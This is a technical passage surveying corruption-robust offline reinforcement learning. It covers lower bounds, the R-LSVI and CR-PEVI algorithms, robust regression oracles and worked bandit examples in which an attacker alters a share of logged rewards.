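Arm 1 makes up a share p of the log, with p at least ε, and its average recorded reward is 1/2 + ε/(2p). Arm 2 makes up the rest and has an average of 1/2. Two worlds could have produced this log:

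- The log is clean, and arm 1 really has the mean 1/2 + ε/(2p). It is the better arm.
- Arm 1 really has the mean 1/2 − ε/(2p), so it is the worse arm, and the attacker has turned some of its zeros into ones.

In the second world, where the log is corrupted, the attacker has to raise the average of pN records by ε/p. This takes pN · ε/p = εN changes, which is exactly the attacker's budget. A learner whose loss on clean data vanishes as the log grows must choose arm 1, because the log may be clean. In the second world, that choice gives a loss of ε/(2p), which is 1/2 when p = ε.

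For a log of 100,000 records and ε = 0.001, arm 1 has 100 records and every one of them shows a reward of 1:

| | Clean world | Corrupted world |
|---|---|---|
| True mean of arm 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True mean of arm 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Records the attacker changed | 0 | 100 |
| κ of the better arm | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| Loss from choosing arm 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss from choosing arm 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

As before, the number of arm 1's records can by chance slightly exceed the budget, so the theorem guarantees that the attacker succeeds only with probability at least 1/4. If arm 1 is a little rarer, say p = 0.9ε, the attacker can almost always rewrite all of arm 1's records in a large log.

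Randomising does not help, because a learner that picks arm 1 with probability q loses (1 − q)/2 in the clean world and q/2 in the corrupted one. The two losses always add up to 1/2, so reducing one increases the other. A learner that always allows for a corruption share of 0.001 would choose arm 2 and miss the better arm whenever the log is clean, as with too large a margin in the click example.

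The result is stronger than it may look, because the learner is allowed to know a good deal. It may know that the attacker altered either nothing or up to a share ε, and it may know ε. It lacks only the one fact of whether an attack took place. But Zhang and colleagues also assume that the learner does not know κ. If a hospital had independent reasons to believe that its doctors already use the best treatment at least half the time, the best arm would have a κ of at most 2. That would rule out the clean world in the table, and the learner could safely choose arm 2. So outside knowledge about coverage can partly replace knowledge about corruption. (How anyone could estimate ε in practice is a separate problem.)

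The result changes under full coverage, which Zhang and colleagues define as the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ν being at least some ξ > 0, so that every direction has a minimum amount of data. They show that robust regression then works without a penalty for scarce data, and without knowing ε or ξ if the regression routine doesn't need them. With unlimited data and reward noise of ordinary size, its loss levels off at order H³ε/ξ.

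The two explanations still exist under full coverage, but confusing them causes a smaller loss. With two arms, ξ is the share of the rarer one, and a learner that treats the log as clean loses at most ε/(2ξ) in the corrupted world. If arm 1 makes up 10 percent of the log and ε is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.005 instead of 0.5. This protection disappears as ξ falls towards ε. Zhang and colleagues call full coverage a strong assumption.

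Later work gives some guarantees for learners that do not know the corruption budget C, provided it is small. In the 2024 paper by Ye and colleagues, the learner fixes a tolerance C̄ in advance. If the actual corruption stays below C̄, the guarantee holds with C̄ in place of C, but if it exceeds C̄, there is no useful guarantee. They prove this for online learning and note that something similar holds for offline data with full coverage. With a tolerance of about √T, the added error on clean data is at most the same order of magnitude as ordinary sampling error. The 2023 paper by Ye and colleagues suggests a similar default for offline learning, but its conclusion lists the unknown corruption level as an unsolved problem.

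This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns corruption of a fixed share of the data. A tolerance of √T is 1,000 units for a million trajectories and 10,000 units for a hundred million. If altering one trajectory uses one unit, the tolerated share falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percent as the log grows. In a one-step log of a million records, an attacker within this tolerance can still alter every record of an action that has fewer than 1,000.

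### Trying the rare arm again

An online learner in the same position can try arm 1. Suppose it will act 100,000 times and the attacker can alter 100 of the rewards it receives. If it tries arm 1 in 1,000 of those rounds, the attacker can move the arm's average reward by at most 0.1, which is far too little to make an arm that never pays look like one that always does. In the corrupted world, each of these trials loses 0.5, for a total of 500, or 0.005 per round when averaged over all 100,000 rounds. An offline learner that picked arm 1 would lose 0.5 in every round.

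Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to this ability to collect fresh data with the current policy. They cite their own earlier online algorithm, which finds a policy within order √(κε) of the best for any unknown ε, given an exploration policy that covers the environment well enough. Without such a policy, the best online method they knew of tolerated a corruption share of only about 1/√T over T rounds, though it also did not require the share as an input.

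Online adaptivity has improved since, at least in linear contextual bandits, where the learner chooses among actions described by d features and the available actions can change every round. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that nearly matches the lower bounds for both known and unknown corruption levels and is also near-optimal on clean data.

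*Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) achieves regret, the total loss over T rounds, of order d√T + d^(3/2)·C even when the attacker's budget C is unknown. The paper cites a weaker result for an attacker who sees the learner's action before altering the reward. In that case, regret stays at order d√T as long as C is at most √T, but grows in proportion to T beyond that. This attacker can do more harm by saving the whole budget for rounds when the learner tries the arm that matters.

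On dimension, the contrast between offline and online learning has mostly disappeared. In 2021 the best online lower bound that Zhang and colleagues could cite was of order Hε, with no factor d, and they did not know whether it was tight. In their 2024 paper, Ye and colleagues prove that for some environments every online algorithm has an expected regret of at least

(H − 2)(d − 1)C / 64

even if it knows C. The environment is the one with the hidden best action, now with success probabilities of 3/4 for the best action and 1/4 for the rest. Disguising the best action costs the attacker 2 units each time the learner tries it, so the attacker can disguise it C/2 times at each step of the episode. Until the learner has tried an action about C/2 times, it can't rule out that this is the best one in disguise. With d actions it needs about dC/2 tries, nearly all of them on inferior actions, and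 it has to repeat the search for each step.

The constant is small. With 10 actions, 20 steps and C = 100, the guaranteed regret is about 250, with each episode worth at most 1, and the theorem applies only from about 75,000 episodes on. At 75,000 episodes, the average loss per episode is roughly a third of a percent of that maximum. The order of growth still seems right, because an algorithm in the same paper matches it up to logarithmic factors in linear MDPs. For linear contextual bandits, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) also describes a regret of order d√T + dC as optimal, so the dimension multiplies the corruption there too.

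Online and offline learning also differ in how long the damage lasts. An online learner's regret from a fixed corruption budget C stops growing once the attacker has used up the budget. An offline policy that loses dζ/n per episode has lost about dζ after n episodes of use, and it keeps losing at the same rate until someone retrains it on better data.

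## The view that bounding the altered share covers every attacker: robust regression

A defender rarely knows what an attacker wants, and a defence built against one aim may do nothing against another. Researchers who start from robust statistics therefore assume only that at most a share ε of the records is false, and prove a bound on the loss that holds whichever records the attacker chooses and however the attacker alters them.

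Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, allow an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows which estimator the learner will use. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, stress that this attack model assumes nothing about the false data except their share. Publishing the algorithm therefore does not weaken the guarantee, which also covers new attacks that alter no more than the assumed share of the data. Zhang and colleagues brought this approach to offline reinforcement learning with an algorithm called Robust Least-Squares Value Iteration (R-LSVI).

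### The algorithm line by line

R-LSVI is pessimistic value iteration with a robust regression routine and a larger penalty. Its inputs are a log of N records, the penalty Γ_h(s, a) and the regression routine.

1. Split the log at random into H parts D_1, …, D_H, one for each step, with N/H records each.
2. Set the value after the last step, V̂_{H+1}, to zero.
3. Going backwards from h = H to h = 1, compute the target r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) for each record in D_h, and run the robust routine on the features φ(s, a) and these targets. The result is a weight vector ŵ_h.
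4. Set Q̂_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀŵ_h − Γ_h(s, a), clipped to the range from 0 to H − h + 1.
5. In each state, let the policy take the action with the largest Q̂_h, and let V̂_h be that largest value.

Linear regression is enough at each step because in a linear MDP the expected target is exactly linear in the features for any function V̂_{h+1}. The true right-hand side of the Bellman equation is therefore φᵀw*_h for some vector w*_h, and the learner's error at a state and action is φᵀ(ŵ_h − w*_h), apart from the penalty.

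Besides spreading the false records evenly over the steps, the random split means that V̂_{h+1} comes from different records than the ones in D_h. Without the split, the proof would have to cover every value function that the algorithm might produce, which costs an extra factor of √d in the usual analysis. Zhang and colleagues say that practical implementations can skip the split. (Strictly, the two parts are independent only if the attacker commits to the false records in advance. An attacker who has read the whole log can make false records in one part depend on true records in another.)

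### What the regression routine has to deliver

Ordinary least squares is unsuitable for step 3 because an attacker can move the fit arbitrarily far by giving a single record an enormous reward. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) gave the first polynomial-time regression algorithm that tolerates false features as well as false targets. The algorithm looks for a linear function that fits some large subset of the data well. Searching every subset would take too long, so it solves a convex relaxation of the problem.

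Zhang and colleagues treat the routine as a black box, or oracle, and state what it must achieve. The features x have length at most 1, and each clean target is xᵀw* plus noise with standard deviation γ. In R-LSVI, γ is at most σ + H/2, where σ is the noise in the rewards and the rest comes from the randomness of the next state. The *parameter guarantee* applies if the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ] is at least ξ:

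‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ c₁ · ( γ√poly(d) / (ξ√N) + γε/ξ )

The *prediction guarantee* applies to any distribution ν of the features:

E_ν[ (xᵀ(ŵ − w*))² ] ≤ c₂ · ( γ² poly(d)/N + γ²ε )

The parameter guarantee limits the error in every direction of the feature space. The prediction guarantee limits only the average squared error over situations like those in the log, and all of that error may occur in one rare situation. The prediction guarantee's dependence on ε is the best possible in general, because if an action makes up a share ε of the log, the attacker can rewrite all its records and cause an error of order γ for that action, which adds about γ²ε to the average.

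No routine can work without a condition on the clean data. Bakshi and Prasad prove that a bounded covariance is not enough, even if the clean targets contain no noise. Suppose a feature is zero except in a share ε of the records, where it equals 1/√ε. Its variance is about 1, so it matters for prediction, but an attacker can delete every record that contains information about it. Bakshi and Prasad therefore require the high moments of the features to stay in proportion to their variance. Zhang and colleagues' limit on the length of the features excludes such large values, but the same problem returns once ξ is as small as ε.

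Fast methods also have limits. Adil and colleagues study Gaussian features with an unknown covariance matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is ρ times its smallest. Known polynomial-time methods come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error for any ρ, but they need on the order of d²/ε² records. Adil and colleagues' near-linear-time method needs about d/ε⁴ records and has an error of order σ√(ερ), where σ is again the noise level. At ε = 0.01, it needs fewer records than the polynomial-time methods only when there are more than roughly 10,000 features, ignoring constants and logarithms. It also works only if ερ is below some constant.

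Under full coverage, this last condition is easy to meet. Features of length at most 1 give ρ ≤ 1/ξ, so ερ is small whenever ε is well below ξ. Under partial coverage, ρ can be arbitrarily large. Adil and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms may then need about ε²d² records, or dε²ρ² if that is smaller, to do much better than always predicting zero. With a million features and ε = 0.01, ε²d² is 100 million. Efficient algorithms therefore have trouble achieving the prediction guarantee when coverage is poor, which is exactly when the learner relies on it.

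Protecting the recorded states and actions, so that an attacker can alter only rewards and next states, might reduce the error. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies the corresponding regression problem, in which the features are clean and each target is false with probability ε. In principle, the error then goes to zero as the data grow, even if ε stays fixed. The paper's estimator concentrates on records with large features, where a false target changes the estimated slope least. But it has to search all directions of the feature space, and the paper gives strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on an error of order ε. If the attacker may also choose which targets to falsify, the advantage of clean features disappears even with unlimited computing power.

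### Full coverage

If every direction of the feature space has at least ξ of the log's weight, R-LSVI can set the penalty to zero. A standard lemma bounds its loss by 2H times the largest error in any Q̂_h. The parameter guarantee, with γ of order σ + H, then gives a loss in a very large log of order

H(σ + H)ε/ξ

or H²ε/ξ if the reward noise is no larger than H. The published theorem has one more factor of H, the H³ quoted earlier. That factor would cover a case in which all the false records land in one of the H parts, which a random split of a large log makes very unlikely. With the best possible coverage, ξ is of order 1/d and the bound matches the unavoidable loss of order dHε except for its dependence on H.

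The learner needs ε as an input only if its regression routine does, and trimming methods often do. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), for example, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues learn rewards from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. Their routine fits the share 1 − ε of the data that the model explains best, so it requires ε.

In the click example, ad A is the rarest of the ten ads, with one percent of the log, so ξ = 0.01. With ε = 0.001, ε/ξ is 0.1, and the lemma allows a loss of 0.2 per display before constants and sampling error. Clicks are either 0 or 1, so no altered record stands out and a robust routine can do little better than take averages. After the 100 alterations, a learner without a penalty therefore shows A and loses 0.05 per display, well within the bound. The theorem still holds even though the attacker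 has achieved the switch, because it only limits the loss that a successful attack can cause.

### Partial coverage and the enlarged penalty

Most logs leave some directions almost empty. The parameter guarantee is useless there, so R-LSVI relies on the prediction guarantee and a penalty. Leaving out constants, sampling terms and a factor of up to √d, the penalty is

Γ_h(s, a) = H√ε · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

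with Λ_h = (3/5) · ( average of φφᵀ over D_h + (ε + λ)I )

where λ is a small number that shrinks roughly as dH/N. The square root, written ‖φ‖ in the Λ_h⁻¹ norm, plays the same part as in the clean-data penalty, but there the penalty shrinks as the log grows, whereas the factor H√ε does not.

To show that this penalty is large enough, write ‖v‖_M for √(vᵀMv) and Σ for the clean average of φφᵀ. In a large log the prediction guarantee says that ‖ŵ_h − w*_h‖_Σ is at most of order H√ε. Now replace Σ by M = Σ + (2ε + λ)I. If the weight vectors have length of order H, the added part contributes only about H²ε to the squared norm, so the bound keeps its order. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

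|φᵀ(ŵ_h − w*_h)| ≤ ‖ŵ_h − w*_h‖_M · ‖φ‖_{M⁻¹} ≲ H√ε · ‖φ‖_{M⁻¹}

The learner cannot compute M, because the attacker may have altered the recorded features too. An attacker can, for instance, insert false records of a rare action to make it look common and so shrink its penalty. But when features have length at most 1, altering a share ε of the records can raise the average of φφᵀ by at most ε in any direction. M contains 2ε where Λ_h contains only ε, and this extra ε offsets the increase. So, with high probability, Λ_h is no larger than M in any direction, and the penalty computed from Λ_h is at least as large as the one the proof needs.

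The true Bellman value therefore lies within Γ_h of φᵀŵ_h at every state and action, whichever records the attacker chose. The attack on ad A had broken this premise. Because the confidence set contains the true value again, the loss is at most twice the expected penalty along the comparison policy's path, as on clean data.

It remains to bound that expected penalty. Averaged over the log's own distribution, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is at most d, the number of features. The comparison policy uses each direction at most κ times as much as the log does, so its average is at most κd. Using Λ_h in place of Σ changes this only by a constant factor, and the sum over H steps gives

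SubOpt(π̂, π̃) ≲ H²√(dκε)

plus a sampling error that vanishes as N grows. Zhang and colleagues' own bound contains a further √d, because they allow the unknown parameter vectors to have length up to √d. The algorithm doesn't need κ. It does need ε, or an upper bound on it, since ε appears both in the multiplier and in Λ_h, and the two-armed bandit described earlier shows that no cleverer algorithm can dispense with this knowledge altogether.

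With separate features for each action, the penalty in a one-step problem becomes √(ε/ν(a)), which is 0.32 for A and 0.04 for B on the click log. Without the sampling terms, the lower bounds are 0.28 and 0.51, so the learner keeps B. But if the log were clean and A's true mean were 0.80, A's lower bound would be 0.48, and the learner would still reject A even though it is better by 0.25. With the simple margin ε/ν(a), which is 0.1 for A and 0.002 for B, the learner would also keep B under the attack, but it would accept A in the clean case.

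### Why neither known penalty is tight

That simple margin is a special case of a penalty from earlier work on online learning, Hε√(φᵀΛ⁻²φ). This penalty grows linearly with ε, whereas R-LSVI's grows with the square root of ε. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in a simulation with N = 1,000,000 records, ε = 0.01 and H = 1. They drew three-dimensional features from a truncated Gaussian whose covariance had eigenvalues 1, 1 and λ_min, and lowered λ_min step by step to make data scarce in one direction. For 1,000 test points, they computed both penalties and the largest error an attacker could cause by changing rewards and next states.

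With good coverage, the linear penalty was only slightly above the largest possible error. The square-root penalty was much looser: if all three eigenvalues are 1, it exceeds the linear penalty by a factor of 1/√ε, which is 10 here. As λ_min fell, the linear penalty rose steeply, while the largest possible error and the square-root penalty stayed bounded. The linear penalty is at most HNε/λ, where λ is the regularisation constant, set to 1 in the simulation. This limit is 10,000 here and grows with the size of the log. The square-root penalty averages at most √(0.01 · 3) = 0.17, however scarce the third direction becomes.

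The linear penalty is too large in scarce directions because it is calculated as if every false record could have its full effect in the scarcest direction. In well-covered directions, the square-root penalty is too large because it allows for the whole average error falling on the one action under consideration. A learner could subtract the smaller of the two at each state and action, at least if the attacker changes only rewards and next states. However, Zhang and colleagues expect that a tight result needs a new penalty.

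The linear margin is enough when state–action pairs are separate. Each of the d pairs contributes at most κε to the average of ε/ν(s, a) along the comparison policy's path, so the average is at most dκε. Shared features make the problem harder. For linear MDPs, Ye and colleagues (2023) obtain a corruption term of order dζ/n, which is linear in the budget, but only when the log covers every direction. In 2026, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* still describes the field's bounds as scaling with ε under uniform coverage and with √ε under weaker coverage.

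The looseness can grow when other methods build on R-LSVI. Mandal and colleagues use it as a black box for learning from preferences, where the reward function is uncertain and the learner must search for the worst plausible one. R-LSVI returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so they estimate gradients from these inexact values, and the error bound then scales with ε^(1/4) instead of √ε. The search needs on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ runs of R-LSVI, or about 10¹³ for H = 20 steps, d = 10 features and ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors. A new method they designed, which also returns gradient information, recovers √ε with far fewer runs, under a different coverage assumption.

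### Heavy-tailed rewards and exact recovery

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL* that a learner can still find the best policy from slightly corrupted data, even when the bound on its loss never reaches zero. The learner can rank the best action first even if its estimate of every action's value is biased.

They work with separate state–action pairs and allow heavy-tailed rewards, which occasionally take extreme values. They assume that for some γ between 0 and 1 (not the noise level above), the average of |r − E[r]|^(1+γ) is at most σ^(1+γ). If γ is below 1, the variance may be infinite. The learner estimates each mean reward with a trimmed mean. It splits the recorded rewards into two halves, uses one half to set a low and a high cut-off, then clips the other half to that range and averages it. The corruption error is of order σε^(γ/(1+γ)), and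 they prove that no estimator has a better order. For ε = 0.0001, this is 0.01σ if the variance is finite (γ = 1) and about 0.05σ if γ = 1/2. Estimated next-state values are bounded by H, so for transitions the learner uses plain averages and subtracts εH.

Exactness depends on the action gap Δ, the smallest amount by which any suboptimal action falls short of the best one, over all states that an optimal policy visits. If

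2H · ( Cσε^(γ/(1+γ)) + εH ) < Δ

where C depends only on γ, and the log contains enough records of the optimal policies' actions, the learned policy is optimal with high probability. Chen and colleagues could have compared the loss with the gap between the best policy and the next best, but that condition is much stricter. If a wrong action costs 0.2 in a state that only one episode in 1,000 reaches, the action gap is 0.2 and the gap between policies only 0.0002.

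Their attacker is weaker than Zhang and colleagues' in one important respect. The limit ε applies separately to the records of each state, action and step, so the attacker cannot concentrate all its alterations on a rare action. On the click log with ε = 0.001, it could alter only one of A's 1,000 records. The 100 alterations in the example are 10 percent of A's records, but the theorem requires a share below 1/32, about 3 percent.

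Exact recovery is still possible against the stronger attacker if the margin for each action reflects how many records that action has. With the margin m/N(a), the loss relative to B was at most 0.016. If every other ad is at least 0.05 worse than B, a learner with a loss that small must have chosen B. The altered records raised A's average by 0.1, twice the gap between the ads, but the bound depends only on the uncertainty about B. An attacker therefore gains nothing by concentrating on a rare bad action, as long as the learner's margin for that action is wide enough.

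### More features than records

Tran and colleagues study a sparse setting, where only s of the d features matter. Under full coverage, value iteration with a sparse robust routine needs no penalty in this setting. Its corruption term is of order H³s√ε/ξ, compared with H³√d·ε/ξ for Zhang and colleagues' method under the same scaling. The sparse method can give a meaningful bound with far fewer records, but its corruption term is smaller only if s is below √(dε). With 10,000 features and ε = 0.001, at most three features can be relevant for this to hold.

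Under partial coverage, the penalty brings back the dependence on d. The estimated and true weight vectors each have at most s non-zero entries, so they differ in at most 2s places. The learner doesn't know which places, so a penalty that is valid at every state and action has to cover the worst 2s features for each state-action pair separately. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common pairs, each with its own feature, so that d = 10,000, and let s = 10. At most 20 pairs can have wrong estimates, but any pair might be one of them, so the learner must penalise all 10,000. The average squared norm in the penalty is then 10,000, although no single set of 20 features accounts for more than 20 of it.

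The effect is smaller in Tran and colleagues' own example, where features are 0 or 1 at random, because the worst-case choice of features only doubles the squared norm. They identify an obstacle to the usual proof but do not show that every form of value iteration must fail.

Value iteration needs a penalty at every state and action because it chooses its policy after estimating the values, and so tends to pick actions whose values are too high. Tran and colleagues reverse the order with an actor-critic method, which alternates between two parts. The actor proposes a complete policy. The critic then looks for the weight vectors that give this policy the lowest value at the starting state, subject to three constraints:

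- the weights for each step stay close to the robust regression estimate, measured in the norm of the log's features
- their absolute values sum to at most H + 1 − h
- at most s of them are non-zero

The actor raises the probability of actions to which the critic assigns high values, and the cycle repeats. The critic has to be pessimistic only about the total value of a fixed policy, so it no longer needs a separate worst-case allowance for the error at each state.

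The regression routine behind the √ε bound is slow because it must choose both the best 1 − ε share of the records and the best s features, and choosing the best subset of features is NP-hard in general. The fast routine has a squared prediction error of order √ε instead of ε, which is why its final bound contains ε^(1/4). The slow routine also needs more data, on the order of s/ε² trajectories, before corruption dominates its error. Ignoring logarithms, that is 10 million trajectories for s = 10 and ε = 0.001.

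Even with the fast routine, the critic's search remains the bottleneck because of the limit on non-zero weights. Dropping that limit would make the search easier but could bring back a factor of √(κd). Tran and colleagues suspect that an efficient version will need stronger assumptions about how the log was collected.

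## The same view with less weight on influential records

R-LSVI's guarantee covers a small share of false records, however false they are, but not an attacker who distorts every record slightly, because the altered share is then 100 percent. Ye and colleagues (2023) handle this case by assuming a limit on the total distortion ζ. Under that limit, an attacker does the most damage by distorting records that strongly influence the fit, so Ye and colleagues' learner gives those records less weight.

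### Why least squares fails

In a one-step problem, record i contains a state–action pair z_i and a reward

y_i = f̄(z_i) + ζ_i + η_i

where f̄ is the true mean reward, η_i is ordinary noise and ζ_i is the distortion. The sizes of the distortions add up to ζ. Least squares picks the function f̂ with the smallest squared error from a class ℱ that contains f̄ and whose members take values between 0 and 1. Expanding the squares splits its error into three terms, for fit, noise and corruption:

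Σ (f̂ − f̄)² = Σ [ (f̂ − y)² − (f̄ − y)² ] + 2 Σ (f̂ − f̄)η + 2 Σ (f̂ − f̄)ζ

The fit term is never positive, because no function in ℱ fits the recorded rewards better than f̂. The noise term is of order ln 𝒩, where 𝒩 is the covering number of ℱ, roughly the number of functions needed to approximate every member closely. The corruption term can be as large as 2ζ. A confidence set around f̂ therefore needs a radius of order

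√(ζ + ln 𝒩)

to be sure of containing f̄. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the log, ζ grows in proportion to the log and the radius grows with its square root.

In the click example, ζ is 100, and the Hoeffding intervals correspond to ln 𝒩 of about 1.84. Dividing the radius by the square root of each ad's record count gives penalties of 0.32 for A and 0.045 for B, almost the same as R-LSVI's penalties.

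The bound of 2ζ is far too high for common actions, because it is reached only if f̂ misses the truth by 1 at every altered record. Using the whole budget on B moves B's average by 0.002, so the corruption term is 2 · 100 · 0.002 = 0.4 instead of 200. Using it on A moves A's average by 0.1 and makes the term 20. The corruption term therefore depends as much on the altered records' influence on the fit as on the size of the distortion.

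### The uncertainty weight

He and colleagues introduced a weight based on influence for online linear bandits, and *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extended it to nonlinear functions and to tasks with several steps. The offline version divides the squared error of record i by

σ_i² = max( 1, U_i/α )

where α is a chosen constant and U_i is the uncertainty of the record:

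U_i = sup over f, f′ in ℱ of |f(z_i) − f′(z_i)| / √( λ + Σ_j (f(z_j) − f′(z_j))²/σ_j² )

Here λ is a regularisation constant. U_i is large if two functions can agree on almost the whole log and still differ at z_i. For linear functions, U_i is at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the weighted sum of φφᵀ over the log. The inverse square of this bound is the effective number of records in the direction φ. A record loses weight because it could do a lot of damage if it were false, whether or not it looks false. The formula contains no rewards, so an attacker who alters only rewards cannot change the weights.

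Suppose the mean reward is w times a single feature x, and the log has 10,000 records with x = 0.1 and 100 records with x = 1. An attacker with a budget of 50 can move the least-squares estimate of w by 0.25 by corrupting the records with x = 1, but by only 0.025 by corrupting the others. With α = 0.0095, the records with x = 1 get a weight of about 0.1 and the others keep a weight of 1. The attacker can then move the estimate by only 0.045, whichever records it corrupts. The weighting also raises the standard error from ordinary noise by about 29 percent.

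To see what this does to the radius, let L be the weighted error Σ (f̂ − f̄)²/σ_i². By the definition of U_i, the error at record i is at most U_i√(λ + L). Dividing by σ_i², which is at least U_i/α, leaves at most α√(λ + L). The weighted corruption term is therefore at most 2αζ√(λ + L), and leaving out λ and constant factors gives

L ≲ ln 𝒩 + αζ√L, and so √L ≲ αζ + √(ln 𝒩)

If α is √(ln 𝒩)/ζ, the radius is 2√(ln 𝒩) and no longer grows with ζ. But a small α increases the uncertainty at rare actions, because records with less weight contribute less information.

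### Computing the weights

There is a circularity here, since each weight depends on all the others. He and colleagues avoid it online by computing each new weight from earlier records only. An offline learner has all the records at once, so Ye and colleagues iterate:

1. Set every σ_i² to 1.
2. Compute every U_i with the current weights, and set the new σ_i² to max(1, U_i/α).
3. Repeat step 2 until no σ_i² has grown by more than a factor of two in one round.

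The σ_i² never decrease from round to round, because raising them shrinks the denominator of U_i. They also never exceed the larger of 1 and 1/(α√λ), so they converge. Stopping early leaves each σ_i² within a factor of two of what the formula requires, which changes only the constant in the bound on the radius.

For ad A, with ζ = 100 and α = 1.36/100, σ² rises from 1 to 2.33 and then to 3.55, where the procedure stops. Without the stopping rule, σ² would approach 5.42. Ad B has 50,000 records and keeps σ² = 1 throughout.

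### CR-PEVI and its guarantee

Corruption-Robust Pessimistic Value Iteration (CR-PEVI) is pessimistic value iteration with these weights. Working backwards, it does the following at each step h:

1. It computes the weights from the recorded states and actions of step h.
2. It fits f̂_h by weighted least squares to the targets r + f_{h+1}(s′), where f_{h+1}(s′) is the largest estimated value of any action in the next state.
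3. It forms the confidence set of all functions within radius β_h of f̂_h in the weighted norm.
4. It computes b_h(s, a), which is the same ratio as U_i, but taken at any pair (s, a) and over functions in the confidence set.
5. It sets f_h = max(0, f̂_h − β_h b_h) and picks the action with the largest f_h in each state.

The radius β_h is of order αζ_h + √(ln 𝒩), where ζ_h is the part of the corruption that falls on step h, and α is H√(ln 𝒩)/ζ. With n trajectories and rewards scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1, the loss relative to the optimal policy is of order

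H√( CC · ln 𝒩 / n ) + ζ · CC / n

The weighted coverage coefficient CC is n times the average of (b_h/σ)² along the optimal policy's path, taken at the step where that average is largest. Here σ² is the weight formula's value for the pair the policy visits. Where σ exceeds 1, σ² equals b_h/α, so b_h equals (b_h/σ)²/α. The average penalty at these pairs is therefore at most β_h · CC/(nα). Substituting the values of β_h and α and summing over the steps gives a bound of ζ · CC/n.

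Besides a known ζ, the guarantee requires the class ℱ to contain the optimal Q-function and the Bellman update of any function with values between 0 and 1, a condition called completeness. Ye and colleagues also assume that the possible penalty functions b_h have a bounded covering number.

CC involves only the optimal policy's path, but it contains the weights, which depend on ζ through α. To remove them, Ye and colleagues assume a well-explored log, meaning that the coverage constant C(ℱ, μ) from their lower bound is positive. They prove that CC is at most 1/C(ℱ, μ), so the bound becomes

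H√( ln 𝒩 / (n · C(ℱ, μ)) ) + ζ / (n · C(ℱ, μ))

In a linear MDP with the best possible coverage, this is of order Hd^(3/2)/√n + dζ/n, and the corruption term matches the lower bound. With 10 features, 20 steps, a million trajectories and ζ = 1,000, the sampling term is 0.63 and the corruption term is 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The sampling term would remain larger until ζ reached about 63,000.

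The well-explored assumption is so strong that plain least squares satisfies a bound of the same order. Let D be the largest difference between f̂ and f̄ at any pair. The assumption gives n · C(ℱ, μ) · D² ≤ Σ (f̂ − f̄)², and the unweighted corruption term is at most 2ζD. Solving the resulting inequality for D gives

D ≲ √( ln 𝒩 / (n · C(ℱ, μ)) ) + ζ / (n · C(ℱ, μ))

Summing such errors over the steps gives the same bound on the loss without using weights or a penalty, and without knowing ζ. The proof by Ye and colleagues also shows that on a well-explored log every weight stays at 1 unless ζ exceeds H√(n · C(ℱ, μ) · ln 𝒩). Below that level, CR-PEVI is ordinary pessimistic value iteration with a somewhat larger radius. The argument for using weights therefore depends on logs with partial coverage, where only the bound with CC applies.

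### Separate state–action pairs

If we ignore λ, the weights can be worked out by hand for a one-step problem in which every state–action pair has its own value. All k records of a pair have the same uncertainty and so the same σ². Weighted least squares therefore weights them equally, and its estimate of the pair's value is the plain average. In the click example, A's estimate after the attack is 0.60 with or without the weights.

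The protection comes from the penalty. The pair's effective number of records is k/σ², so its uncertainty is σ/√k. If the pair is rare, the weight formula requires

σ² = σ/(α√k), and so σ = 1/(α√k)

This applies when k is below 1/α². The uncertainty is then 1/(αk), and multiplying it by the radius αζ + √(ln 𝒩) gives the penalty

ζ/k + √(ln 𝒩)/(αk)

The most an attacker with budget ζ can move the average of k records is ζ/k, so the first part of the penalty is exactly the largest possible shift. The second part allows for noise, and with α = √(ln 𝒩)/ζ it also equals ζ/k. A pair with more than 1/α² records keeps full weight and has a penalty of 2√(ln 𝒩/k). Both cases fit one formula:

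penalty = 2 · max( ζ/k, √(ln 𝒩/k) )

This is between one and two times √(ln 𝒩/k) + ζ/k, the sum that the simple rule gives by adding the margin ζ/k to the usual radius. So for separate pairs, the weighting gives the same margin that fixed the click example, up to a factor of two.

| Penalty rule, with ζ = 100 | A: 1,000 records | B: 50,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with radius √(ζ + ln 𝒩) | 0.32 | 0.045 |
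| Uncertainty weights | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| Simple margin plus usual radius | 0.14 | 0.008 |

With uncertainty weights, the lower bounds on the altered log are 0.40 for A and 0.54 for B, so the learner keeps B. If the log were clean and A's true mean were 0.80, A's lower bound would be 0.60 and the learner would correctly switch to A. With R-LSVI's penalty, it would stay with B. These figures omit the large constants in the published proof. The proof multiplies αζ by 24 in the radius, and that term alone would give A a penalty of 2.4, which is more than the range of possible rewards.

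The weights also cancel in CC when the pairs are separate. The ratio (b/σ)² is 1/k for both rare and common pairs, so CC is the average of n/k along the optimal policy's path. That average is at most κd, where d is the number of pairs. The corruption term is then of order κdζ/n, which is linear in ζ and requires good coverage only of the optimal policy.

The cancellation can fail when pairs share features. A record may lose weight because one of its features is rare, even if it matters to the optimal policy only for a common feature. Newer papers have not solved this problem. Tran and colleagues require coverage of only one policy, but their loss grows with √ε. They list the 2023 result by Ye and colleagues as requiring uniform coverage.

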